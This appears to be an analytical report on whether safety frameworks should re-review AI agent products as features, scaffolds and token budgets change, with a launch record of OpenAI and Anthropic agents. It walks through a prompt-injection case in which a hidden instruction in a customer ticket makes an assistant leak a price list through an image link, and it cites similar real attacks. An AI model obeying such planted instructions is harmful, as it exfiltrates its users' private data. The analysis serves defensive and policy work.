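| Month | New feature | What it adds | What a review of that feature alone would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searching the firm's internal documents | Private data | Only staff write the documents and only staff see the answers |
| March | Summarising support tickets from customers | Untrusted content | A malicious ticket could spoil a summary |
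| May | Showing images in answers | An outside channel | Some images may load slowly or look wrong |

In June an attacker submits a ticket containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to look up the firm's price list and show an image from the attacker's website, with the prices written into the image's web address. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's tickets, the assistant reads the instruction, finds the prices and produces the image link. To display the image, the product requests that address from the attacker's server, which now has a copy of the prices. The employee sees a normal summary with a broken picture.

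The assistant did this without any dangerous capability. It searched a document and formatted a link, as the company built it to do. The three reviewers didn't do their jobs badly either. The image feature is harmless in a product that has no private data, so a reviewer who looks only at images has no reason to object. The company would have had the same problem if it had launched the features in a different order, because the last one would still have completed the set.

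Real products have had this problem. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which a web page with instructions in tiny type got Google's Antigravity coding tool to collect a user's credentials and send them to a malicious site. Sometimes a single tool creates the problem. GitHub's official connector for AI agents could read strangers' public posts, open private code and publish changes, so a careful review of the connector alone could have found the danger.

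Willison says suppliers quickly fixed almost all of the cases he lists, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Such fixes change the system but not the model, which supports the critics' view that the problem lies in the system. But he adds that suppliers can't protect users who themselves combine tools from different sources.

Reviewers can record whether each feature brings in private data, untrusted content or an outside channel, and look harder at any product that has all three. This spares them from studying every combination of features, which would be impractical because a product with 20 features has 1,140 possible sets of three. The method works only for combinations that somebody has already understood, and there may be others that nobody has described yet.

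The example shows why somebody should review the whole system, but not that the review belongs in a safety framework. A stolen price list is a matter for an ordinary security team. A framework review is justified only if such combinations can lead to catastrophe.

### Almost every release changes the system

The critics' case is weakest on which changes should trigger an audit. Sharkey and colleagues say that even a new system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a deployed model, could change a system enough to warrant another audit. Companies can edit those instructions at any time. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work in July 2026 and, in Willison's words, has been "furiously iterating on it ever since". If every change required a full audit, either OpenAI would have to stop changing the product or the audits would become a formality.

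Sharkey and colleagues deliberately put safety ahead of cost, although they believe developers could carry out all their proposals. A more practical reply is a materiality test, under which a developer reviews only changes that could significantly affect the risk. Goemans and colleagues provide some support for this, saying that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully advance what AI can do, and that standard tools and prompting methods are now so common that they don't alter the case for a model's safety. They would focus on the few systems that are much more capable than their underlying model.

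That test would greatly reduce the work, but it would also exempt all three features in the office assistant, along with the overnight mode and the looser permissions, because none of them makes the system better at a dangerous task. To answer the critics, a materiality test therefore has to cover access as well as capability. It might cover any change that gives strangers a new way to influence the agent, gives the agent a new way to affect the outside world, or removes a check that an earlier assessment relied on.

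The developer also has to choose which earlier version to compare each release with. If staff always use the previous release, they could remove ten approval steps one at a time and judge every removal minor. Comparing with the last fully reviewed version will show them that all ten steps are gone.

Even a good test depends on the people who apply it. Goemans and colleagues concede that rules for how companies manage risk can turn into box-ticking, and so could a materiality questionnaire. The questionnaire would still be cheaper than auditing every change and would leave a record for someone to check later.

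### Whether OpenAI has already conceded the argument

OpenAI accepts much of the critics' reasoning. Its Preparedness Framework lists significant new features as a possible reason for review. Under the framework, OpenAI will also judge how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", taking its safeguards into account. As a safeguard, it may restrict a dangerous model to people who won't misuse it, so the same model could be safe enough to deploy to one group of customers but not to another.

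OpenAI's later documents go further. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company says that "system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, may address harmful manipulation better than testing models before deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on certain internal uses and training runs because these could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect "the environments in which" future models operate. In November, it added that controls on the system become more important as a model gains broader access.

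But OpenAI hasn't accepted that a change in access is enough to bring a product under the Preparedness Framework, which still depends on capability thresholds. OpenAI examines the system around a model in detail only once the model is dangerous enough.

If OpenAI sold the office assistant with a model well below the High threshold, none of the three features would require a framework review, separately or together. Even if the model were above High, a Safeguards Report about biological weapons might not mention image links. OpenAI could fairly reply that a leaked price list falls far short of its definition of severe harm. Sharkey and colleagues would still want an audit when the company proposed each feature, because a change in affordances is enough to trigger one, even if nobody has shown that the model is close to a threshold.

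## How much scaffolding adds to a model that has already been tested

Testing a model once is enough only if later scaffolds add no more than the safety margin allows. Researchers have run many experiments that keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. Some showed gaps of 25 points or more between scaffolds, while others showed no difference distinguishable from the variation between runs of the same scaffold. Many of the large gaps come from comparing a sound setup with one that lacks something the model needs, so a developer that tests with a sound setup should expect smaller gains later. But nearly all of this evidence comes from coding, general computer work and puzzles, and very little from the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks cover.

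### Gains expressed as training compute

It is hard to compare a five-point gain on a maths test with a five-point gain on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, got around this by converting both into training compute. They called their measure the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the improved score through training alone.

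Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths, although GPT-3 had received about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the tools therefore helped more than a twentyfold increase in training compute. The tools included a translator, but they did not improve the model's performance on translation.

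Scaffolds could also improve performance a lot. With an agent scaffold called LATS, which explores many possible solutions and learns from failed attempts, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with a basic prompt on short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 was trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved performance on these problems more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. It also made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce.

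Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning a model to use one typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. They relied on published results, often from the papers that introduced the techniques, and ran no experiments of their own. They warned that researchers may have chosen benchmarks that exaggerated the benefits, and they had little confidence in any single estimate.

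Many of the comparisons also used a baseline with no tools and a plain prompt, which is much weaker than the setup OpenAI now promises to use in its tests.

### A fivefold gain with no new training

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute and tests it in a plain chat window, where it solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The company then builds an agent scaffold, with which the same model solves 52%. To reach 52% in the chat window, the company would have needed to train a model with 500 units. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 500 / 100 = 5.

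Under Anthropic's 2023 fourfold rule, a new model trained with 400 units would have needed new tests. The scaffold raised the score more than that model would have, but the company did no training, so only the separate three-month schedule would have led to a test.

Now suppose the company had run its first test with a decent scaffold, worth as much as tripling the training compute relative to a chat window. The new scaffold is worth a fivefold increase over the chat window, so it would add only 5 / 3, or about 1.7 times, to that test, which is well short of four. If the company had already tested the model in the new scaffold, launching the agent would add nothing to the measured capability.

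More training usually makes a model better at many tasks, whereas a scaffold designed for coding might not help at all with biology. So a fivefold gain on one benchmark doesn't make the system equivalent to a model trained with five times the compute.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The model's best score was 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

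The first scaffold, the Standard harness, gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting turned off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this was 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

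OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

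OpenAI trains its models with both of these features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. The 37-point gap for Astra therefore probably reflects how much the model loses without features it was trained to use, rather than how much a scaffold can add. If OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous capabilities in its normal setup, the results would already include the benefit of both features. An outside tester using a generic scaffold without them could seriously underestimate the model.

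Choosing the wrong baseline can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% figure in its opening summary. TNW found that people had widely compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so much of the apparent jump between the two models came from the change of scaffold.

### An outsider's system on ARC-AGI-2

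A scaffold sometimes adds something that the developers' own products lack. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for an earlier set of visual puzzles. The system generates possible answers separately through text, images and code, and then a judge model compares the reasoning behind all of them. It can therefore pick a correct answer that only a minority of the attempts reached.

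A system built by Land, an independent researcher, scored 72.9% on ARC Prize's semi-private test, at about $39 a puzzle. The best standalone model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. A developer that had tested only its model would have underestimated what one outsider could achieve by almost 19 points.

This comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect as well as ARC Prize's test of Astra did, because some of the gain may come from making more attempts. Land also found that detailed prompt templates and repeated refinement made the results worse, so a more elaborate scaffold doesn't necessarily improve performance.

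### Coding agents that gain little

Companies have put a great deal of work into their coding agents. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether these agents outperform a simple research scaffold. It compared them by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop that takes one action at a time. It also ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has the model rate them. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

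The products may have been at a disadvantage, because their makers designed them for users who check in during the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. METR also thought its versions of the two products could be improved. But quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in software projects. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold to see how much the results varied by chance, which most earlier studies had not done.

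Switching to another scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as running the same scaffold again. Switching to another model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in a minimal scaffold with only a command line, and 38 in a third scaffold, OpenCode.

Liu and Han ran Opus 5 on 45 tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code, and it came within one task of its results in the current release. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of another scaffold, which found no significant gain in scores although token use nearly doubled. If a year of product work adds this little, a capability test could stay valid for months. However, 45 tasks are too few to be sure. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison of this size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

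There were exceptions. With one of the Qwen models, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when a response hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than the minimal scaffold on the hardest tasks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives more weight to scaffolds. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, more than any other choice a tester makes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly after a February 2026 upgrade, but the upgrade changed the scaffolding, test environments and token limits together. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, because Liu and Han cite evidence that scores from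 ten runs of an unchanged setup on this benchmark can vary by up to 6 points.

Changing the scaffold may affect the cost of a task much more than the success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, while the tokens needed per solved task differed by up to 40 times. A test that reports only success rates would miss the difference in tokens. If a new scaffold made an attack 40 times cheaper, a criminal could attack many more targets for the same money.

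### Studies that found large gaps

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder tasks. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in a scaffold called OpenHands and 30% in one called PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60% there and 49% in OpenHands.

Opus 5 solved 17 more of the 63 tasks in OpenHands, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. If a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as it did on Liu and Han's hardest set, about 8 of the 63 would change, and some of those changes would cancel out. Li and colleagues scored each task only once, so the smaller gaps in their study are less certain.

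Much of the trouble Li and colleagues found was mundane. PI's command line had no default time limit, so 34 runs across two of the benchmarks got stuck on their last command. OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the agent kept repeating the same failed action, and in 48 of these Kimi K3 was sending an incomplete edit command. The models started nearly all the repairs that the researchers examined closely, so the scaffold mattered mainly by determining whether the model received a usable error message.

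A developer that tested Opus 5 only in PI would have got a result 27 points too low, a gap far larger than the 15-task margin in the earlier example of 100 hacking tasks. Testing it in Claude Code, the company's own product, would have narrowed the gap but not closed it, because Opus 5 solved 49% of the tasks there, 8 points fewer than in OpenHands.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace registered his predictions before the tests. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 points if he left out attempts affected by a software fault, or 14 if he counted them as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. He had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support this.

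However, Starace's simplest scaffold used different web tools from the other two, so the tools may explain part of the gap. He also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A scaffold that adds a separate planning step could well help more under those conditions than in normal use.

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) shows that a scaffold's handling of memory matters more when the model can read less text at once. Lewis compared two versions of a scaffold. One kept the whole conversation in view until it ran out of room. The other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model kept repeating itself. When the model could read only about 20,000 tokens at once, the second version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With room for about 262,000 tokens, the two versions performed about equally well on the same tasks. Lewis built the scaffold and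 developed its settings partly on tasks from the same benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

### Larger budgets in cyber tests

A product can also give a model more time to work. Testers usually limit the number of tokens an agent may use on each task, and a low limit can hide what the agent can do. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that success on its cyber tasks rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

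AISI and the security company Irregular each found that larger token budgets improved the performance of both older and newer models on private cyber tasks, but that newer models made better use of the extra tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* adds that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. A budget that was more than enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

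A larger token budget is the clearest way for background execution to increase measured capability. Suppose a company tests a model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and then launches an overnight mode that lets it use 20 million. The product could complete tasks that the model failed in testing, even though the model and its tools are the same. The company could avoid this by testing with a budget at least as large as any planned product will allow, though long runs cost more.

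AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures cyber time horizons, so that it can compare models over time. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the institute said that without the limit, success rates would be too high for it to calculate time horizons.

### Why the results conflict

The table compares some of the results for a single model. It gives the gap between the best and worst scaffold in percentage points.

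| Study | Model and test | Gap | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra, puzzle games | 37 | The weaker scaffold discarded the model's reasoning |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, hard command-line tasks | 27 | Not fully explained, but poor handling of failed commands may have contributed |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7, assistant tasks | 14 or 28 | Separate planning, different web tools, or both |
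| Lewis | Qwen3.6, coding with little room | 17 | The weaker scaffold filled up with old output |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5, larger coding set | 2 | None identified |

The gap between two scaffolds depends a lot on the quality of the weaker one. One badly connected scaffold is enough to produce a large gap, even if all the good ones perform equally well. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. This also makes it hard to conclude much from *Harness Effect* (Donahue, 2026), which compiles 64 pairs of results with a median gap of 16 points. A developer that starts with a good scaffold needs a margin only for later improvements, which may be much smaller than these gaps.

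Scaffolds probably matter more for long tasks in which the agent has to build on its own discoveries. An agent fixing a software problem can reread the files if it forgets something, but an agent playing a game with hidden rules may have no record of what it worked out earlier unless the scaffold keeps one.

Developers have also trained models to do much of what scaffolds used to do. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues counted step-by-step reasoning and web browsing as enhancements to a finished model. OpenAI now trains its models to reason before they answer or use a tool, so a test of the model already includes that gain. Some models can also build part of their own scaffold. When ARC Prize let Astra run code during the puzzle games, it wrote its own planners, search programs and notes. A model that can do this may need little scaffolding beyond a command line.

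But training a model to use particular features can also make it depend on them, as Astra's two scores suggest. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. So a developer can't assume a minimal scaffold gives a fair result just because the model is very capable.

For ordinary coding, these results mostly support the view that a developer can test a model once per review period, provided the test uses several good scaffolds, the features the model was trained with and a large token budget. Land's system suggests that an outsider may still find something better, so the developer would also need a safety margin.

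### What remains unmeasured for dangerous capabilities

None of these scaffold comparisons used tasks related to biological or chemical weapons. AISI's cyber tests come closest to measuring the abilities the frameworks cover, but they varied the budget, not the scaffold. A developer setting a safety margin for weapons-related tasks therefore has to extrapolate from software repair and puzzles.

Existing cyber tests are also becoming too easy to show further gains. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. OpenAI says that Astra scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench. A better scaffold can't raise a perfect score, but it might still help a model break into a real organisation with active defenders.

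Li and colleagues added no persistent memory to the scaffolds they tested, and the other coding studies measured separate attempts at individual tasks. These results also can't show whether an agent would get better at hacking a particular company if it kept notes over several weeks, as a new memory feature might allow.

Finally, some tools let a model do things it otherwise couldn't. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that planned chemical experiments and ran them through laboratory robots. They couldn't express this as a compute-equivalent gain, because no amount of extra training lets a model handle chemicals without equipment. To measure how well a model would use such equipment, a developer has to include the equipment, or a realistic simulation of it, in the test.

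## Which agent products were reviewed under a safety framework

OpenAI has published safety framework findings for three of its agent products, Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent, but it trained a new model for each. No launch described here is a clear case of a developer publishing a framework assessment because it added features to a model it already sold. A new model doesn't guarantee publication either, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card.

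This record covers only what companies published, which may be less than what they reviewed.

### The launch record

The table covers agent launches with a reasonably full public record, plus two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra, for comparison. The delay is the time between launch and the publication of safety findings.

| Launch | Date | New model? | What the developer published | Delay | Finding |
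|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Yes | System card with framework ratings | None | Medium for persuasion, Low in three other categories |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Yes | System card with framework ratings | 23 days | Medium in all four categories |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | No system card | – | OpenAI didn't class it as a frontier model |
| Operator, moved to o3 | 23 May 2025 | Yes | Addendum to the card for o3 and o4-mini | None | OpenAI kept the same layers of safeguards |
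| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Yes | System card with framework ratings | None | High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| Claude for Chrome, pilot | August 2025 | Unclear | Prompt-injection tests | None | Product-level results |
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025 | Unclear | No card of its own by the end of 2025 | – | – |
| Claude in Chrome, fewer approvals by default | August 2026 | Not needed for this change | Prompt-injection tests | None | Product-level results |
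| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | Framework rating | None | Critical for cybersecurity |

OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use also have their own cards, according to the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products described below.

### Operator and the two tests OpenAI reran

Operator used a browser by looking at screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI trained its model for this on top of GPT-4o. The Preparedness Framework had four risk categories at the time. OpenAI carried over GPT-4o's ratings for two of them, persuasion and cybersecurity, and identified two of its other tests that computer use could plausibly affect.

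One test measured whether Operator could use outside resources, such as biological design software or a DNA supplier's website, to complete a step in making a biological agent. It succeeded 1% of the time. In one task, it reached the right page of a genetic database on every attempt but then misread or miscounted the letters on the screen.

The other test measured whether the agent could acquire resources and run AI models by itself. Operator rented a powerful computer online in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed instructions, but did poorly at editing code and using a terminal. OpenAI rated it Low in both categories.

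Those ratings depended a good deal on the interface. On one step of the second test, creating a Bitcoin wallet, GPT-4o had succeeded 86% of the time, while Operator succeeded 10% of the time. OpenAI found that Operator made mistakes because it almost always read text such as wallet addresses off the screen instead of copying and pasting it. If OpenAI had later given the same model a good terminal, the Low rating for autonomy might no longer have held. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a terminal six months later, but it trained a new model for that product and carried out a new assessment.

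The Operator assessment is still the closest in this record to a review of a feature. OpenAI identified the new ability, reran the tests whose results it might change and relied on older results for the rest. A company could do the same when it adds a browser to an existing model, with far less work than a full round of testing. But the company has to guess correctly which results the feature could affect. OpenAI assumed that computer use wouldn't change the cybersecurity rating, which was probably reasonable for an agent that struggled with a terminal but would be much riskier for a model like Astra.

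The card also reports ordinary product failures. Without safeguards, Operator made 13 mistakes in 100 everyday tasks. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI handled these failures separately from the framework ratings.

### Deep research and the 23-day gap

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its Pro plan. *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch announcement, says the tool ran on a version of o3 trained for browsing the web and analysing data. OpenAI had not yet released o3 itself.

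OpenAI released deep research without a system card. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, pointed out in *We're in Deep Research* (2025) that OpenAI had given capability scores but no safety results, and hadn't explained why. OpenAI then added a statement to its announcement, which a forum copy, *OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT*, dates to 3 February. It said it had tested and reviewed the early version of o3 under the framework and rated it Medium, and it promised a system card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan.

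OpenAI kept that promise by publishing the card on 25 February, the same day it opened deep research to Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the company finished its framework evaluations and governance reviews before launching deep research to Pro users. OpenAI then used the weeks before the wider release for more human and automated testing of selected risks. The framework evaluations covered both the launched model and a research version without the final safety training, with and without browsing. The accompanying scorecard shows Medium in all four categories, the highest level at which OpenAI's rules then allowed deployment.

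OpenAI explained the gap by saying that it tests before even a limited release but has to publish its safety findings only when a new model reaches Plus users, free users or developers who build on its models. Mowshowitz disagreed with this threshold because anyone could pay $200. He considered the launch strongly against the spirit of the Seoul commitments. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed that gradual deployment has value but added that "that doesn't mean 'anything goes'" for a $200 product.

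I think the critics are right about catastrophic misuse. A small launch reduces errors and ordinary abuse roughly in proportion to the number of users, but a subscription fee won't deter an attacker determined enough to attempt a biological weapon. If OpenAI's account is accurate, though, it had finished the framework tests by launch and was late only in disclosing them, so the missing card was not proof of a missing review.

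Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI had published its safety findings for a different model, o3-mini, two days before launching deep research, apparently without using deep research in the tests. He argued that OpenAI should use it in all framework testing of new models from then on. A developer that relies on testing each model once with strong tools has to allow for much stronger tools appearing soon afterward, as happened here.

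### ChatGPT agent and the precautionary High rating

ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, is the clearest case of a framework review changing how OpenAI treated an agent product. OpenAI treated the launch as High for biological and chemical risk and turned on the safeguards required at that level. It did so without definitive evidence that the model met its definition of High, which is being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

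OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was only a little better. In explaining its decision, OpenAI wrote that each recent gain might seem minor on its own, but that together such gains could push a model over the threshold. A company that loosens permissions one step at a time can cross a threshold in the same way, although OpenAI was writing about gains in capability.

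It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tools. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. They found it better than o3 on tasks that benefited a lot from finding and analysing many sources, and roughly as good on other tasks. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which probably exaggerates the gap. On a separate set of 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models.

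These results fit the view that access to sources can make a model more dangerous. But they don't isolate the effect of access, because OpenAI had also trained the model to use its tools. A better-controlled experiment would have given o3 the same browser, terminal and time.

Partway through SecureBio's tests, the agent's behaviour apparently changed. It had been working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but it began answering after a single step that usually took about 15 seconds. On the questions SecureBio was then testing, which covered work with pathogens and in molecular biology, the agent scored below o3. OpenAI doesn't explain what caused the change. If it was a change to the product, adjusting the software was enough to make an outside assessor underestimate the system.

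In cybersecurity, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 and did not reach the High capability level. No model completed a simulated attack on an online retailer's network, either unaided or with a rough plan from testers.

OpenAI also restricted some features at launch. It disabled ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker couldn't use a prompt injection to extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. It limited the terminal's internet access to downloading images and certain datasets. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of these restrictions, but it didn't say that lifting them would require a new assessment.

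The card describes the safety of an agent without memory and with a restricted terminal. Turning memory on later would probably not change the biology rating, since remembering a user's preferences doesn't add to the model's knowledge of virology. OpenAI would need to redo the prompt injection assessment, because it had counted the absence of memory as one of its protections.

### GPT-4.1, a new model without a card

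OpenAI doesn't publish a framework assessment for every new model. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, unlike its earlier fine-tuned models. GPT-4.1 was a family of models with improvements in coding, following instructions and handling long inputs.

When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policy, a spokesperson pointed to the framework's test of whether a deployment has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. OpenAI did publish the *o3 and o4-mini system card* that spring. It describes their launch as the first under version 2 of the framework, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results.

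If GPT-4.1 was clearly less capable than models OpenAI had already cleared, the company would have learned little about catastrophic risk from a full assessment. But OpenAI's answer, as CyberScoop reports it, included no test results, so outsiders had to trust its judgement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said people could reasonably disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but that OpenAI should have been clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment to test them.

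SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in a financial adviser chatbot that had 11 security rules. Across more than 1,000 simulated cases, the chatbot was three times as likely to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse with GPT-4.1 as with GPT-4o. Part of the problem was that SplxAI had written the chatbot's instructions for GPT-4o. It got better results after spending four to five hours writing new ones.

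SplxAI's results show that a new model can make an existing product less safe while posing no catastrophic risk. This doesn't mean OpenAI was wrong to leave GPT-4.1 out of its framework reviews, because a financial chatbot that wanders off topic is far less serious than the harms the framework covers. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, expected many businesses to upgrade because OpenAI had presented GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to its most popular model for companies. Those businesses needed product testing, which a framework review wouldn't have given them.

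### Launches that only added features

The best comparison would be between two launches that differed only in whether the company had trained a new model. The launches of Operator and Atlas are fairly close to this.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3 (OpenAI, 2025). The product and its layers of safeguards stayed the same, and OpenAI published an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card. Five months later, it launched Atlas, a new browser with a built-in agent. Atlas was a much more visible change for users, but OpenAI had not published a separate system card for it by the end of 2025.

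OpenAI might reply that the ChatGPT agent card already covered an agent of this kind. That is a good answer for biological knowledge, which doesn't depend on the browser around the model, but a weaker one for prompt injection, where the risk depends heavily on the user's accounts and the sites the agent visits.

Claude in Chrome is a purer example of a feature change, because Anthropic could have relaxed the agent's approval rules in August 2026 without new model weights. The attack success rates Anthropic published are useful evidence about the change, but they aren't an assessment against the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

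A card can become outdated as its product changes. The one that the AI Agent Index counts for Claude Code dates from 2025 at the latest, so it can't cover Anthropic's 2026 decision to make automatic approval the default on several plans. Anthropic could choose to discuss that change in its regular Risk Reports, along with Cowork, its agent for office tasks.

ChatGPT's expanded memory and scheduled tasks, both from 2025, are the clearest examples of memory and background execution being added to a mass-market product. They are also the hardest for outsiders to judge, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish a decision that a feature falls outside its framework.

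The pattern therefore fits the idea that developers publish framework reviews for new models but not for new features. It doesn't prove this, because developers often launched new models and features together. OpenAI trained Operator's model to use a mouse and keyboard, and deep research's model to search and browse, because its existing models weren't good enough at these tasks. Anthropic likewise introduced computer use in October 2024 alongside an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

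This may matter more in future because newer models can already use unfamiliar tools and even write their own, as Astra did in ARC Prize's puzzle games. A product team may soon be able to build an agent like Operator around a model that needs no further training. If companies publish framework findings mainly for new models, such a product could launch with less published evidence than Operator did.

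### The AI Agent Index

A few launches from three companies are weak evidence about the rest of the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

The sample of 30 products came from 95 candidates, found mainly through searches by language models. To qualify, a product had to work with limited supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skill. It needed some sign of importance too, such as 10,000 searches or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had signed the Seoul commitments. The sample consisted of 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

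Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product using only public information, without testing the agents, and a second person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

The main results on safety were:

- four agents had a system card specific to the agent: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use
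- 25 had no published results from the developer's own safety tests
- 23 had no information about testing by third parties
- 15 referred to a safety framework of some kind, including broad ones such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only two products, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, have a dedicated card. Whether Codex and Claude Code also count may therefore depend on how separate a document has to be. At least one of these two cards belongs to a product that came with a new model, and Google's, as its name suggests, covers a model built for computer use.

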